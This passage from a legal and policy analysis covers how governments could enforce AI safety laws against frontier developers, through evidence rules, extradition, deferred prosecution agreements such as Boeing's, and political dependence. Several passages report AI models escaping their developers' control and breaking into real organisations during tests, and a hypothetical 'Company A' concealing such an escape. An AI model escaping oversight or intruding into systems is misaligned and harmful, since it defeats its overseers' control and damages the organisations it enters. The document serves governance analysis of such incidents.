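Adverse inferences, in which a court assumes that missing evidence was damaging, are of limited help. In American federal civil cases, a judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The authority must therefore prove the same intention as in a prosecution, though to the lower civil standard. In a criminal trial, jurors may treat the deletion of records as a sign of guilt, but this cannot make up for every gap in the evidence, and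 in the United States they may not hold a defendant's refusal to testify against him. English courts may draw an inference against a suspect who fails to mention a fact that he later relies on in his defence, but they cannot convict him on that alone.

### Evidence and suspects abroad

If Company A did its second run in another country, the false figure would still be a crime where it filed the report, but the evidence would be hard to get. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its ordinary document powers to make KBR, an American engineering company with no business of its own in Britain, produce papers held abroad. The monitoring rules in ControlAI's British draft have a similar limit. The government could designate only suppliers of computing capacity in the United Kingdom, so no British register would record a run in Texas.

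Under a 2019 UK-US agreement, British investigators can request data directly from American cloud providers, but only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The draft's concealment offences have a maximum of two years. Raising that to three would let investigators use the agreement, though they still could not use it to target an American company.

Britain and the United States extradite people to each other only for conduct that both treat as a crime punishable by at least a year in prison. A manager who lied to a government about compute could probably be extradited, since both countries punish false statements of some kind, but one who kept quiet about the model's escape probably could not, because American federal law does not make that silence a crime. Some countries do not normally extradite their own citizens, as the Volkswagen cases showed.

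Nobody can be extradited over the EU's fines for frontier developers, because those fines are administrative. American courts also generally refuse to collect other countries' penalties. The Commission's leverage over an American developer therefore comes mainly from the developer's European business. For example, the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested in California. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. On this reading, the Act would cover Company A if its escaped model had reached European computers. The companies may well contest this reading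 in court, and a legislature could settle the point in one sentence by covering any model that gains access to a computer in its territory.

### Settling with the company

Even a strong case may never reach a jury. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge and suspend it while the company pays a penalty, admits the facts and improves its controls. If the company complies with the agreement for a set period, often three years, prosecutors drop the charge.

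Boeing's case is close to Company A's. In January 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the plane's flight-control software. It was charged with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and a prosecutor could bring the same charge over Company A's false figure. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty.

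In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the department made a new deal that required no conviction. The judge dismissed the case that November, saying he disagreed with the department's decision but had no power to prevent it. A jury had already acquitted the only individual to stand trial. Boeing is a major defence contractor, and a conviction might have endangered its government contracts, although nobody has shown that this decided the outcome.

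Repeat offending is common enough to make such agreements look weak. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements were with companies that had settled with it before. This range doesn't measure how many companies reoffend, because it counts settlements rather than companies and leaves out those that reoffended without being caught.

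Prosecutors still have good reason to settle with a developer, because a settlement can put a monitor inside the company within months, while a trial might begin after the model is obsolete. The settlement should at least include a full public account of what the company hid, since there will be no trial to produce one. Britain would have to change its law to allow such settlements, because its deferred prosecution agreements cover only a list of mainly economic crimes.

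### Sparing or singling out a developer

Governments increasingly depend on the companies they would have to prosecute. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI. Such a decision may be easier there because the attorney general is elected separately from the governor.

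Federal prosecutors answer to a president who favours letting AI companies police themselves. The day before Bonta announced his subpoena, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, so the European Commission has to weigh a trade dispute when it considers a fine.

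The opposite danger is that officials target a company they dislike. OpenAI says that the Californian suit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major developer has found. Anthropic had disclosed in July that three of its models broke into real organisations during tests, but the suit does not name Anthropic. The state can answer that OpenAI's breach was larger and that the company admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times, including that breach. But that figure came from OpenAI itself, and a developer that had counted less carefully would have given the state less evidence.

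American courts rarely accept selective prosecution as a defence. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the accused must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and acted from a discriminatory motive. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an accused developer might not find another similar enough for comparison. A better safeguard would be to require the prosecuting authority to publish its reasons whenever it prosecutes, settles or drops a case, so that outsiders could compare how it treats each developer.

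### What drafting and money can fix

The table ranks the obstacles from the easiest to remove to the hardest.

| Obstacle | Would better drafting remove it? | Would more resources remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| No power to demand records after an incident report | Yes | No |
| No duty to keep logs | Yes | No |
| Maximum sentence too low for help from abroad | Yes, where an agreement exists | No |
| Too few technical investigators | No | Mostly, if salaries can compete |
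| Hidden runs that nobody notices | Partly, by protecting and paying informants | Partly |
| Doubt about what a manager intended | Partly, through notices and signatures | Partly |
| Suspects and records in an uncooperative country | No | No |
| A government that depends on the developer | Slightly, by requiring published reasons | No |

The first three problems cost almost nothing to fix, and the most urgent is the FRONTIER Act's lack of investigative power. Hiring more investigators would achieve little under that bill, because they could not demand the logs they need.

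Doubt about intention ranks low in the table because good drafting only changes which facts the prosecutor must prove. If Company A kept no message about the deletion and the manager who ordered it stays silent, the state may have to settle for a civil penalty for the missing logs.

A government's dependence on AI companies could grow as AI models do more of its work. A legislature can slightly reduce the effect on enforcement by letting more than one authority bring a case, as the United States does when states and federal agencies investigate the same company. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead replace state duties on audits and incident reports with federal ones, leaving enforcement to the federal government, which buys the most AI.
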